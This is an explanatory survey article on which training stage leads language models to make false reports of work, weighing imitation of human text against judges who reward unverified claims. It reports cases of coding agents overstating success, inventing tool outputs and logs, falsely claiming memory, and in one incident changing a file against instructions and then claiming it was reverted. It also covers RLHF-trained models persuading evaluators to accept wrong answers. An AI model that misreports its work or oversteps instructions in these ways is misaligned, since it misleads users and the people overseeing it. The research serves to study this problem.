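# Which stage of training makes language models report work they did not do?

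## False reports of work and the stages of training

Language models often describe the work behind their answers. A model may write that it checked a calculation, that it remembers what a user told it last week, or that it ran a program and the tests passed. Sometimes the model did not do the work, or did it but the result did not support the claim. Developers train language models in stages, each with its own data and measure of success, and there are competing accounts of which stage causes these false claims.

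*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a coding agent, a language model connected to tools for editing files and running commands, to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to set up the tables, and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread the routine only after the user objected. The routine discarded every statement of SQL, the language of database commands, because each chunk of SQL began with a comment, so the agent's edit, though real, had not created the tables.

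### What a process report is

A process report is a model's statement about what it checked, remembered or executed to reach an answer. Testing one requires the execution record, the log of tool calls, outputs and messages from the session. A process report is false when the record contradicts it or does not support it.

An agent can run a check and still report the result falsely. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for formatting and style faults, and filtered its output down to a single line. That line showed that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, but not whether it had found any faults. The agent reported "All clean," and a later run found a formatting error.

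*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational assistants with memory, reserves its worst scores for false claims of remembering, such as "Yes, I remember when you told me about..." when no such conversation took place. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) gives a milder example from real use. A user explained that a laptop had died in the middle of an earlier conversation about physics, and the model offered to continue that conversation, which it could not see. When another user asked directly whether the model remembered their last conversation, it indicated that it did not.

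The best-known false claims of having run code came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had no tool for running it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) contains a small audit of the same behaviour. The auditors searched stored answers for claims that a machine had run a computation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers, and ten remained after a first review against a written criterion. Two domain experts then confirmed that all ten were fabricated. Ten is a minimum because the search only matched wording and could have missed other cases. The audit shows that the behaviour occurs but does not estimate how often.

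A model makes a false process report when it misstates what it did, for example by saying that it looked up the year of a battle when the session log contains no lookup. The report is false even if the year is right. Giving the wrong year is a factual error about the world, which could not be detected from a session log.

It also differs from a lie. A speaker lies only when they believe the statement is untrue, so calling a model's report a lie requires evidence of what the model represents internally as it writes, which an execution record does not contain. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) sorted 547 confirmed incidents from the public issue trackers of coding tools into 33 types of operational failure. They labelled 86 incidents "deception" (claiming an action or an investigation without evidence of it), 53 "fabrication" (forging the evidence as well, for instance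 a terminal log) and 50 "false assurance" (presenting a flawed or unverified solution with great authority). One incident can carry several labels. They use these labels for patterns in the output and make no claim about intent. In one incident, a user told an agent not to modify existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, claimed to have reverted it, and reported that nothing differed from the original while the change was still there. The record shows that the report was false, but nobody has evidence on whether the model represented the file as still changed.

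### What the study of work reports measured

Yang and colleagues drew two samples from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. Their two main numbers come from different samples.

The first sample consists of claims that an agent admitted were wrong. It draws on *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). For that paper, Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer pushed back, and labelled some of those episodes as inaccurate self-reporting. Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these annotations and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. This left 395 claims, 339 of which had records good enough to establish what had gone wrong. Two of the researchers independently sorted these claims into eleven subtypes, with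 fairly good agreement (average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Overstated success accounts for 235 of the 339 claims (69.3%). In a typical case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done," but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked, so the changes had not reached the pull request. In the other categories, agents misreported an observation (45 claims), credited real work to the wrong file or version (28), or asserted a cause or technical rule without support (42). A few claims fall into more than one category.

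These categories are broader than the definition of a false process report. An agent that wrongly explains how a tool behaves has made a factual error about software, but Yang and colleagues count the error when it is part of a work report. Overstated success is mostly about what the work achieved rather than which steps the agent took. Misreported actions (13 claims) and misreported check results (21) fit the definition most closely, and together they make up about a tenth of the total. In the other categories, the typical false report appears alongside genuine edits and passing tests but claims slightly more than they support.

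Yang and colleagues used a second sample to measure how often reports contain unfaithful claims. They drew 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each, and got 435 reports they could annotate. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it identifiably asserted more than the records established. The lack of a supporting test was not enough. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers warn against treating this as the prevalence in the whole collection, because the developers in it opted into public logging, which favours early adopters, and because the count excludes claims that the records could not settle.

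Neither sample shows which stage of training is responsible, because the agents are finished products and their logs would look the same whether the behaviour came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of all episodes of misalignment, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 while the overall rate of misalignment fell. They suggest this may be because rewards in training favour correct code and answers that look complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. The trend is only weak support for this explanation, since the rise is significant in the pooled data but not in code-editor or command-line sessions taken separately.

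### The four stages and what each one rewards

A model can learn to write a sentence such as "I ran the tests and they pass" at any stage of training, and each stage affects this behavior differently.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a huge amount of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. The objective therefore rewards the sentence about the tests wherever a writer in the training text would have written it, whether or not anyone ran any tests. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no training as an assistant.

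In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training with much the same loss on a smaller set of example answers, written by people or by other models. For *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe from the same institute, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) assembled 939,344 prompts for this stage and had other companies' models write many of the mathematics and programming solutions. SFT trains the model to reproduce the example answers, so if an answer claims that something was verified, the model learns to make such a claim in the same place, whether or not it can verify anything.

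Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of single examples. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without that second model. It trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. Lambert and colleagues used DPO on 354,192 preference examples, many of which compared answers from their own SFT checkpoint with answers from other models. This stage reinforces whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones, which can include how an answer describes the work behind it.

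The last stage is outcome reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the reward depends on the result. When a program verifies the result, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In Tülu 3, the tasks are mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. The model receives a constant reward for a verified answer and none otherwise. The sentence about the tests affects the reward only if writing it changes the result.

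In practice, these stages overlap. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into the later part of pretraining, so their base model has already been trained on text that resembles an assistant's work. Their reinforcement learning also includes general chat, where no program can determine whether an answer is right.

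### Comparing checkpoints of one model

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training, and a checkpoint series has one checkpoint from the end of each successive stage. Researchers can use a series to look for the stage at which a behaviour appears. They give every checkpoint the same prompts and check the process reports in the answers against the execution record. If false reports are rare after SFT and common after DPO, then the DPO stage, with its particular data, added them. The same method works for other properties, such as calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

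Scores that Lambert and colleagues published for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 show that a training stage can improve a model on one measure and worsen it on another. The model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.2 after SFT to 84.3 after DPO and 87.6 after RLVR, while its average on a set of safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5. Testing only the final model would not have shown either change.

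The method needs a record that shows whether the claims are true, and researchers can create one. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a tool call in each of 1,024 test items and made sure the tool returned nothing usable. Any model that then stated the value had invented it. Under a system prompt like those in deployed products, 14.10% of responses were dishonest by their criterion, which also covers refusals that cite a made-up policy or limitation. Records from ordinary work are less conclusive. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a check of ten fixes that agents had announced. In three cases the file showed no modification after the announcement, which could mean the agent never made the fix or had made it earlier.

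The prompt and the harness also have to stay the same between checkpoints, because a change in either could easily be mistaken for an effect of training. Sethi and Kenzhebayev cut the rate of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. The harness, the software that carries a model's requests to its tools and the results back, matters just as much. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), fabricated tool use among failed runs ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models, and the harness caused part of this. Models often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer and ended the session before the tool could run. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of its runs with this harness and in 93.5% with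 a different interface.

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are the main open families with a public checkpoint for each training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the exact releases. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, is another option, and *Represented but misread* (2026) follows it stage by stage alongside OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

| Series | Parameters (billions) | Stages in order |
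|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8, 70, 405 | Llama 3.1 base model, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | base model, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 Think | 7, 32 | base model, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 7, 32 | base model, reasoning SFT, instruction SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | 7 | base model, RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 | base model, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment stage |

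In most series, reinforcement learning comes last, after SFT and DPO. RL-Zero applies it directly to the base model, and Apertus applies it before DPO. These differences in order help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from those of the other stages.

Even open series have gaps. The step from the OLMo 3 base model to the Instruct SFT checkpoint contains two stages, though it looks like one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that the Instruct models first went through the Think models' reasoning SFT. For OLMo 2, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) notes that the institute's own logged SFT run started from a checkpoint that is not public.

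Outsiders can rarely make the comparison with closed models, because their developers sell access to the finished model but keep the base model and intermediate checkpoints private. Many models with downloadable weights are little better for this purpose. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of their own model, has no released base model. Training data are released even less often. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chat models, had released the data from its later training stages. The agents whose false reports are best documented are closed models. Claude models, which Anthropic does not release for download, wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated, so a stage-by-stage account of those agents would have to come from Anthropic.

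## The view that models imitate human reports

On the imitation view, false process reports begin with human writing in the training data. A programmer who answers a question on a forum will often run the code and then write "I tested this on my machine." Developers later collect the post as training data, which includes the sentence but not the test. A model learns where people write such sentences and writes them in the same places without doing the work. SFT continues this process with example answers instead of forum posts.

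### Why next-token prediction favours the claim

Suppose that 30% of forum answers containing a certain kind of code end with a statement that the author tested it, and that every one of these statements is true. During pretraining, a model receives such an answer up to the end of the code and assigns some probability *q* to the statement coming next. Nothing in the text so far shows whether the author ran anything. The model's average loss on this prediction is

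−0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*)

The average loss is lowest at *q* = 0.3, at about 0.61. A model that almost never wrote the sentence, with *q* = 0.01, would have an average loss of about 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model to claim to have run a test as often as people do.

For the human authors, the statement depends on the test. If *R* is the statement and *T* is the test, the rate at which people write it is

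P(*R*) = P(*R* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*R* | no *T*) P(no *T*)

If the authors are honest, the second term is zero, and the whole 30% comes from people who ran their code. The model predicts their text perfectly but learns only the total. When it later answers a question without being able to run code, *T* never happens, but the model still makes the statement 30% of the time, and it is false every time.

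Sometimes the text does show the work, as when someone pastes in a terminal session, and a model can then learn that "all tests pass" tends to follow a log without failures. So the imitation view predicts more false reports where human writing leaves the work out than where it shows it. This fits a chatbot that claims to have run code when it has no tool to do so better than it fits the coding agents Yang and colleagues studied, which overstated their success with the tool outputs in their context. To explain those agents by imitation, one has to add that people also summarise their own work generously.

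### An explanation that does not match the calculation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that explains its work the way people do but does the work differently. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They built a stand-in for the model out of "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to a given output.

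For the sum 36+59, the researchers found two parallel pathways. One made a rough estimate, in which features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the exact last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together the two gave 95. The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The trace of its answer to the sum in this conversation showed the same features as before, so the model had not switched methods.

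Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learns to explain addition by simulating the explanations in its training data. It learns to add through backpropagation, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and nothing in this process makes its method of adding resemble the explanation.

The researchers estimate that the tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish cases that worked. But they tested one of the features directly in a different task, where the model had to predict the year in a journal citation. This also required adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to add.

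The example also differs from most false process reports because the evidence against the explanation comes from inside the model. The session log contains only a question, an answer and the explanation. The example does not show when the false explanation arose, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, the stages after pretraining, so it could have learned the schoolbook account from web pages or from worked solutions in its fine-tuning data.

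### Phrases of self-checking in base models

Base models can help separate these possibilities because they have not been through post-training. Researchers have most closely followed phrases that announce self-checking, such as "Wait" and "let me double-check". These became well known in early 2025 through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The phrases became more frequent during training, and DeepSeek's researchers described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its work. If reinforcement learning had created the phrases, they would be poor evidence that models imitate human reports.

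*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several base models on 500 competition mathematics questions, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. Nearly all the models already produced self-checking phrases. In one solution, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote that it should verify the problem conditions again. People write things like "*awkward silence*" online, and the phrase is hard to explain as a technique for solving problems. Qwen2.5 models tended to write "double-check" and "check again", while Llama models tended to write "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference reflects differences in pretraining data.

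In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In OLMo 3 7B, it occurred about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, the later part of pretraining in which the developers mixed in written-out reasoning. They also compared models by training route, counting a model as using the word if it wrote "wait" at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

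| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training of a base model that writes the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that writes the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

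In the 18 runs in the top row, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. So a model can become much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning without picking up the word. In almost every case Kou and colleagues traced, the word came from text the model had trained on. However, the evidence is observational, and it links the word to a stage of training without identifying the examples responsible.

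Liu and colleagues found self-checking in Qwen2.5's base models and Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait", but the two studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their keyword list because it produced too many false matches. They also counted a question if even one of eight answers contained self-checking, so a behaviour that was rare per token could still turn up on many questions. Liu and colleagues relied partly on a language model to recognise self-checking, and Kou and colleagues found that such judges can be inaccurate. In a blind audit of 60 sentences from the OLMo 3 base model, the rate of real revisions was 26.0% according to their main judge model and 1.3% according to human experts. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring the keyword search and the judge to agree.

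### Whether the written checks do any work

A phrase such as "let me double-check" is an early form of process report, in which the model says it will make a check that it may not make. If people write these phrases when they check and models copy only the wording, the phrases should correlate only weakly with errors or with better answers.

Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when they contained self-checking. They took questions on which at least one of eight answers contained self-checking, drew 100 new answers to each, and compared the accuracy of those with self-checking and those without. In nearly half of the comparisons, the answers with self-checking were no more accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this result, because each comparison was between answers to the same question. However, the model may check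 more when an answer has started to go wrong, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

According to Kou and colleagues, several later studies reached similar conclusions. These studies found that reflection after a model has reached an answer mostly confirms that answer, that many written reasoning steps have little effect on the answer, and that suppressing words such as "wait" only slightly lowers the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. One study's results partly conflict with this view. It found that the text changes direction where measurements of the model's internal state show a shift in what it represents as the answer.

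A model can also show the behaviour without using the words. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of DeepSeek's method in which the model corrected itself in complex ways during training but never adopted the human-sounding "Wait, wait" wording.

Kou and colleagues tested whether "wait" tracks errors at all. They gave OLMo 3 passages of correct solution steps, and copies with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether the word appeared within the next two sentences. The base model wrote it after 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of those without. After reinforcement learning, it did so after 73.7% and 25.4%. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases, *d′*, rose from 0.77 to 1.29. It is calculated as *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false positive rate), where *z* converts a proportion into units of standard deviation.

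So even the base model's use of "wait" depends partly on whether there is an error, at least for inserted arithmetic errors. This fits the imitation argument. People write "wait" more often after a mistake, and because the mistake is in the text, a model trained to predict that text can learn to recognise it as a cue. The text usually doesn't show whether someone ran a program, so the same training gives the model much less evidence about that. The base model also wrote "wait" after about a fifth of the correct passages, so a reader who takes each use of the word as a sign of doubt about a real error will often be wrong.

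### A character learned in pretraining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models imitate whole characters as well as phrases. Predicting what a person will write next requires some representation of that person, so on their account a model learns in pretraining to simulate the many people, fictional characters and machines that appear in its data. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose responses the user reads. The Assistant keeps human traits because the model builds it largely from text by and about humans.

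Imitation of human reports would explain why some false reports contain odd details. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and described mistakes it had made there, such as miscopying by hand a number that had wrapped across lines. Rewarding correct or convincing answers gives a model no obvious reason to mention a brand of laptop, but human programmers usually have laptops and sometimes miscopy numbers from them. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues give a milder and much more common example, in which an assistant says it is "taking another look" at some code.

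Proponents of this view also cite experiments in which training a model on descriptions of an assistant changed how the model behaved. In one, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. If descriptions generally have this effect, documents that describe AI systems as testing their code could make a model more likely to claim it had run tests, even if no document contains a false report.

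There is fairly good evidence that post-trained models reuse machinery from pre-training. Marks and colleagues point out that features found in a model before post-training usually still work as descriptions of the model afterwards, and that models represent the Assistant with many of the same features they use for characters in stories. However, they do not measure process reports before and after post-training. Their account explains why o3 mentioned a MacBook better than it explains how often a model will claim to have run code, since every large model trains on text by people with computers. They are also unsure how complete the account is. In the version on the forum LessWrong, *The persona selection model*, they ask whether models will remain as character-like when developers use more reinforcement learning. This question applies to o3 in particular, because reinforcement learning was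 a large part of its training.

### Copying answers that rest on other people's work

Models also learn to imitate during SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an April 2023 talk on why models hallucinate (state falsehoods as if they were facts), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised learning, or behaviour cloning, is not enough to avoid the problem. Behaviour cloning means training a system to copy what an expert did in each situation.

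The expert who writes an example answer and the model trained on it have different information. Someone writing about a minor battle may remember the date or look it up. Training on that answer teaches the model to state information it has if the date is already in its weights, but to state a date anyway if it is not. The loss is computed the same way in both cases because it depends only on the words of the answer. *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works* (2023), a set of notes, describes the harmful case as training a model to mimic responses that contain information it does not have.

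The problem is worse for reports of work. A developer could in principle test which facts a model knows and remove the examples that go beyond them. But a model without tools cannot run a program, so every example answer that reports running one describes something the model cannot do, whether the answer came from a person or from another model that had the tool.

Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as part of the remedy, since it can reward a model for its own answers and penalise wrong ones. He thought the version then in use was inadequate. According to The Decoder, a news site that covered his views, OpenAI's reward model predicted only which of two answers was better and did not effectively indicate how much better or more correct it was. The people labelling the answers also sometimes lacked the information to verify a statement.

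### What the example answers did to Tülu 3

If the behaviour-cloning argument is right, a model trained on answers that use a tool should act as if it has the tool, even when it does not. Open data makes it possible to test this. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour in Tülu 3, the open model whose SFT data Lambert and colleagues released.

One of the collections in that data, NuminaMath, supplies 6.8% of the examples (roughly 64,000), and 65% of its answers use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, but it sometimes writes SymPy code and then invents the output. Murray and colleagues suspected that LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, was the trigger, because it appears in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts and 0.07% of those in the other mathematics collections. They took questions from a different mathematics dataset and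 added LaTeX without changing their meaning. The final model used SymPy 50% more often on the altered questions, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong.

This is the closest that the published evidence on demonstrations comes to a false process report. A reader who sees a program followed by its output will assume that the program ran, but the session log would show that it did not. The study did not measure how often this happened, because it counted the use of SymPy, and an answer can include SymPy code without inventing a result. The link to NuminaMath also rests on a strong correlation and a test of the trigger, since Murray and colleagues did not retrain Tülu 3 without that collection.

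The researchers did retrain models to study a simpler habit. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct." More than 100,000 SFT examples show the same pattern, and 93% of the examples with the relevant numbering contain the phrase. When the researchers removed the phrase from the training answers, the resulting models never wrote it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When they varied the share of training answers that contained it, the models' rate of using it changed too, as the loss calculation above predicts. The phrase is not a report of work, but the experiment shows that a first-person remark about an answer can come entirely from demonstrations.

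A few hundred examples can be enough to teach a model to give false answers. About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts are questions about when someone invented something he did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers correctly rejecting the false premise. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because it had learned to reject questions of that form whether or not the premise was true. Adding examples with true inventions reduced the error, as did removing the original examples.

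Murray and colleagues call this general problem chunky post-training. Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the examples seldom show where the behaviour should stop. Example answers that include claims of verification can likewise fail to show when a model should not make such claims.

To trace a behaviour to its source, the researchers had a language model describe each training prompt and answer in short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary". They then searched for the training answers most similar to the unwanted behaviour and tallied the features their prompts shared. The search covers only SFT data, so it can find a plausible source there but cannot show that pretraining or preference data contributed less.

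The later stages of training did not remove these habits. Murray and colleagues were surprised that the invented tool outputs persisted even through Tülu 3's RLVR on mathematics. They also tracked three other habits through the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints: short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, code without an introductory sentence, and a style of mathematical solution triggered by elaborate wording. Each grew stronger or weaker from stage to stage in ways the researchers could not predict, and none disappeared. All three came from SFT data, but none is a report of work, so false reports could respond differently to later training.

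Reinforcement learning can sometimes remove a copied phrase completely. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions containing sentences that open with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and it did not write the word once in just over three million tokens. The word also disappeared in a control run with a much higher length limit, so a simple pressure towards shorter answers does not explain the loss. Demonstrations can put a phrase into a model, but whether it survives depends on the later training. Neither study explains why "Wait" vanished while Tülu 3's invented outputs remained.

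### Whether a base model can make a false report

One objection to the imitation view is that a base model does not report anything. Given the start of a conversation between a user and a programmer, it writes the programmer's next line. The programmer may say that he ran the tests, which may be true in the story. Marks and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They consider it sensible to talk about the beliefs and goals of a character in a generated story, but much more questionable to attribute them to the model that generates it. If so, a base model that writes "I ran the tests" would be no more dishonest than a novelist writing dialogue.

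The objection is a good reason not to say that base models lie, but it does not settle where the sentence comes from. A developer can make a rudimentary assistant from a base model without changing its weights, by putting example conversations at the start of the prompt. Marks and colleagues mention an early system that used fourteen of them. If that assistant tells a user that it ran the tests when it did not, the sentence is no longer a fictional programmer's line. It is a false process report about the system the person is using, and pretraining supplied it, with some help from the prompt.

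The objection also complicates comparisons between checkpoints, because a base model's output depends heavily on which character or document its prompt suggests. Liu and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 38.2 when the prompt contained only the question and 0.0 when they wrapped the question in the conversation format that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A base model may make few false claims of work only because its prompt did not call for a character who reports work. A fair comparison would try several prompts, including some in which a person would naturally say what they had tested.

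### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Another objection is that when a recent base model falsely reports work, it may be imitating chatbots rather than humans. Its pretraining data may include conversations in which a chatbot says it has checked its answer.

There is good evidence that some base models were trained on chatbot text. Liu and colleagues found that all the Qwen2.5 base models they tested answered every bare question directly, as a chat model would. A model trained only on ordinary documents often continues the question or changes the subject instead. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math used question-and-answer data from chat models during pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained on each question and answer joined as one text, which would make it resemble a fine-tuned model before any fine-tuning. They regard DeepSeek-V3-Base as nearly a pure base model because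 it was the least likely to answer a bare question. Its "awkward silence" is therefore better evidence of human influence than any output from Qwen, although a model can have seen some chatbot text and still fail to answer directly.

Kou and colleagues found that base models differ greatly in how often they write "wait". The OLMo 2 7B base model wrote it 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. The base versions of MiMo 7B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers included reasoning data in pretraining, wrote it 4.95 and 4.18 times. All four Qwen3.5 base models also used it regularly.

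The objection makes false reports from a recent base model weaker evidence that models imitate human authors. Suppose preference training or reinforcement learning caused an earlier assistant to claim checks it had not made, and its conversations then became part of a new model's pretraining data. The new base model would make the same claims before receiving any reward of its own. Tests on a series of checkpoints would correctly show that the new model learned the behaviour in pretraining, but they would not show that the earlier assistant's rewards had first produced it.

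Older models and earlier checkpoints reduce this problem. OLMo 3 is useful because its developers released the checkpoint from before mid-training, when "wait" was still nearly absent. But in Kou and colleagues' tests, that checkpoint solved only 0.1% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 51.2% for the finished base model, so it might make few claims about checking solutions only because it rarely produces any.

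## The view that judges who cannot see the work reward claims of work

Example answers can teach a model to write that it checked something, and preference training can then make such claims more common. The judge may be a person, the reward model in RLHF, or another language model following written instructions. The judge often reads only the finished answer, so it cannot tell whether the model ran a program or repeated a calculation. If the judge prefers answers that seem careful, training rewards claims of careful work whether or not they are true.

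Judges reasonably favor claims of work, because someone who says they tested their code is more likely to be right than someone who doesn't. A judge without time to test the code therefore gives the statement some credit. That credit is deserved as long as people only make the statement after testing, but a model in training gets it whether or not it tested anything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) attribute the general problem to Goodhart's law, by which human approval becomes a less accurate measure of quality once a model is trained to obtain it.

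### A payoff example

Suppose a judge gives a piece of code 6 points out of 10. It adds 1 point if the answer says that the author tested the code, and subtracts 3 if it discovers that this is false. If the judge discovers a false claim with probability *p*, the claim changes the expected score by

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 3 = 1 − 4*p*

The false claim raises the expected score whenever *p* is below 1/4. For a judge who sees only the answer, *p* is close to zero, so the false claim scores almost 7, while the same code without it scores 6. Actually testing the code also scores 7, unless the test reveals a bug that the judge would have noticed. In general, with a bonus *b* and a penalty *c*, the false claim raises the expected score when *p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*).

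Reward-model training and DPO usually assume that a judge prefers one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference in score. A difference of 1 point means that the judge picks the answer with the claim 73% of the time. Preference training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting checkpoint, with a strength *β*. For two answers that differ only in the claim, the best solution to this trade-off is

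odds of the claim after training = odds before × e^(*b*/*β*)

If the SFT checkpoint makes the claim 30% of the time, as in the forum example above, a bonus of 1 and a *β* of 0.5 raise the rate to 76%. If the checkpoint never makes the claim, the rate stays at zero. So the judge's preference can explain why false reports become common, but not where they first come from. The obvious source is imitation.

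If this view is right, false process reports should rise between the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained one, especially for work the judge cannot check. They should rise less, or fall, if the judge receives the execution record.

### Evaluators with too little time

Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval makes people accept more wrong answers. They used models with about 7 billion parameters that are now several generations old. One model read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained it with supervised fine-tuning, then with RLHF using one of two reward models. One reward model had learned from people's ratings of similar answers and arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena.

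A second model wrote programs. The researchers had too little human rating data to train a reward model for this task, so they imitated how people evaluate programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. All of them earned more for correct judgements.

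The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose by 6.0 points in reading with the first reward model, 9.4 with the second, and 14.3 in programming. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 41.0% of answers before training and 65.1% after it with the first reward model, and 46.7% and 70.2% with the second. On such questions in programming, approval of wrong answers rose by 18.3 points. The evaluators also became more confident in these mistakes.

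Their feedback suggests how the models did it. In the reading task, the trained model picked out or invented favourable evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

This is good evidence that training against a limited judge can increase false approvals, because the comparison is between versions of the same model. It is weaker evidence about process reports, which nobody counted. The evaluators also had the passage and could run the programs, so they mainly lacked time. People who miss errors they could have found may also miss false claims about work they cannot see, but the experiment did not test this. The programming reward came from two automatic tests, so that part of the study is as much about weak outcome rewards as about judges.

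### Summaries that change what a document says

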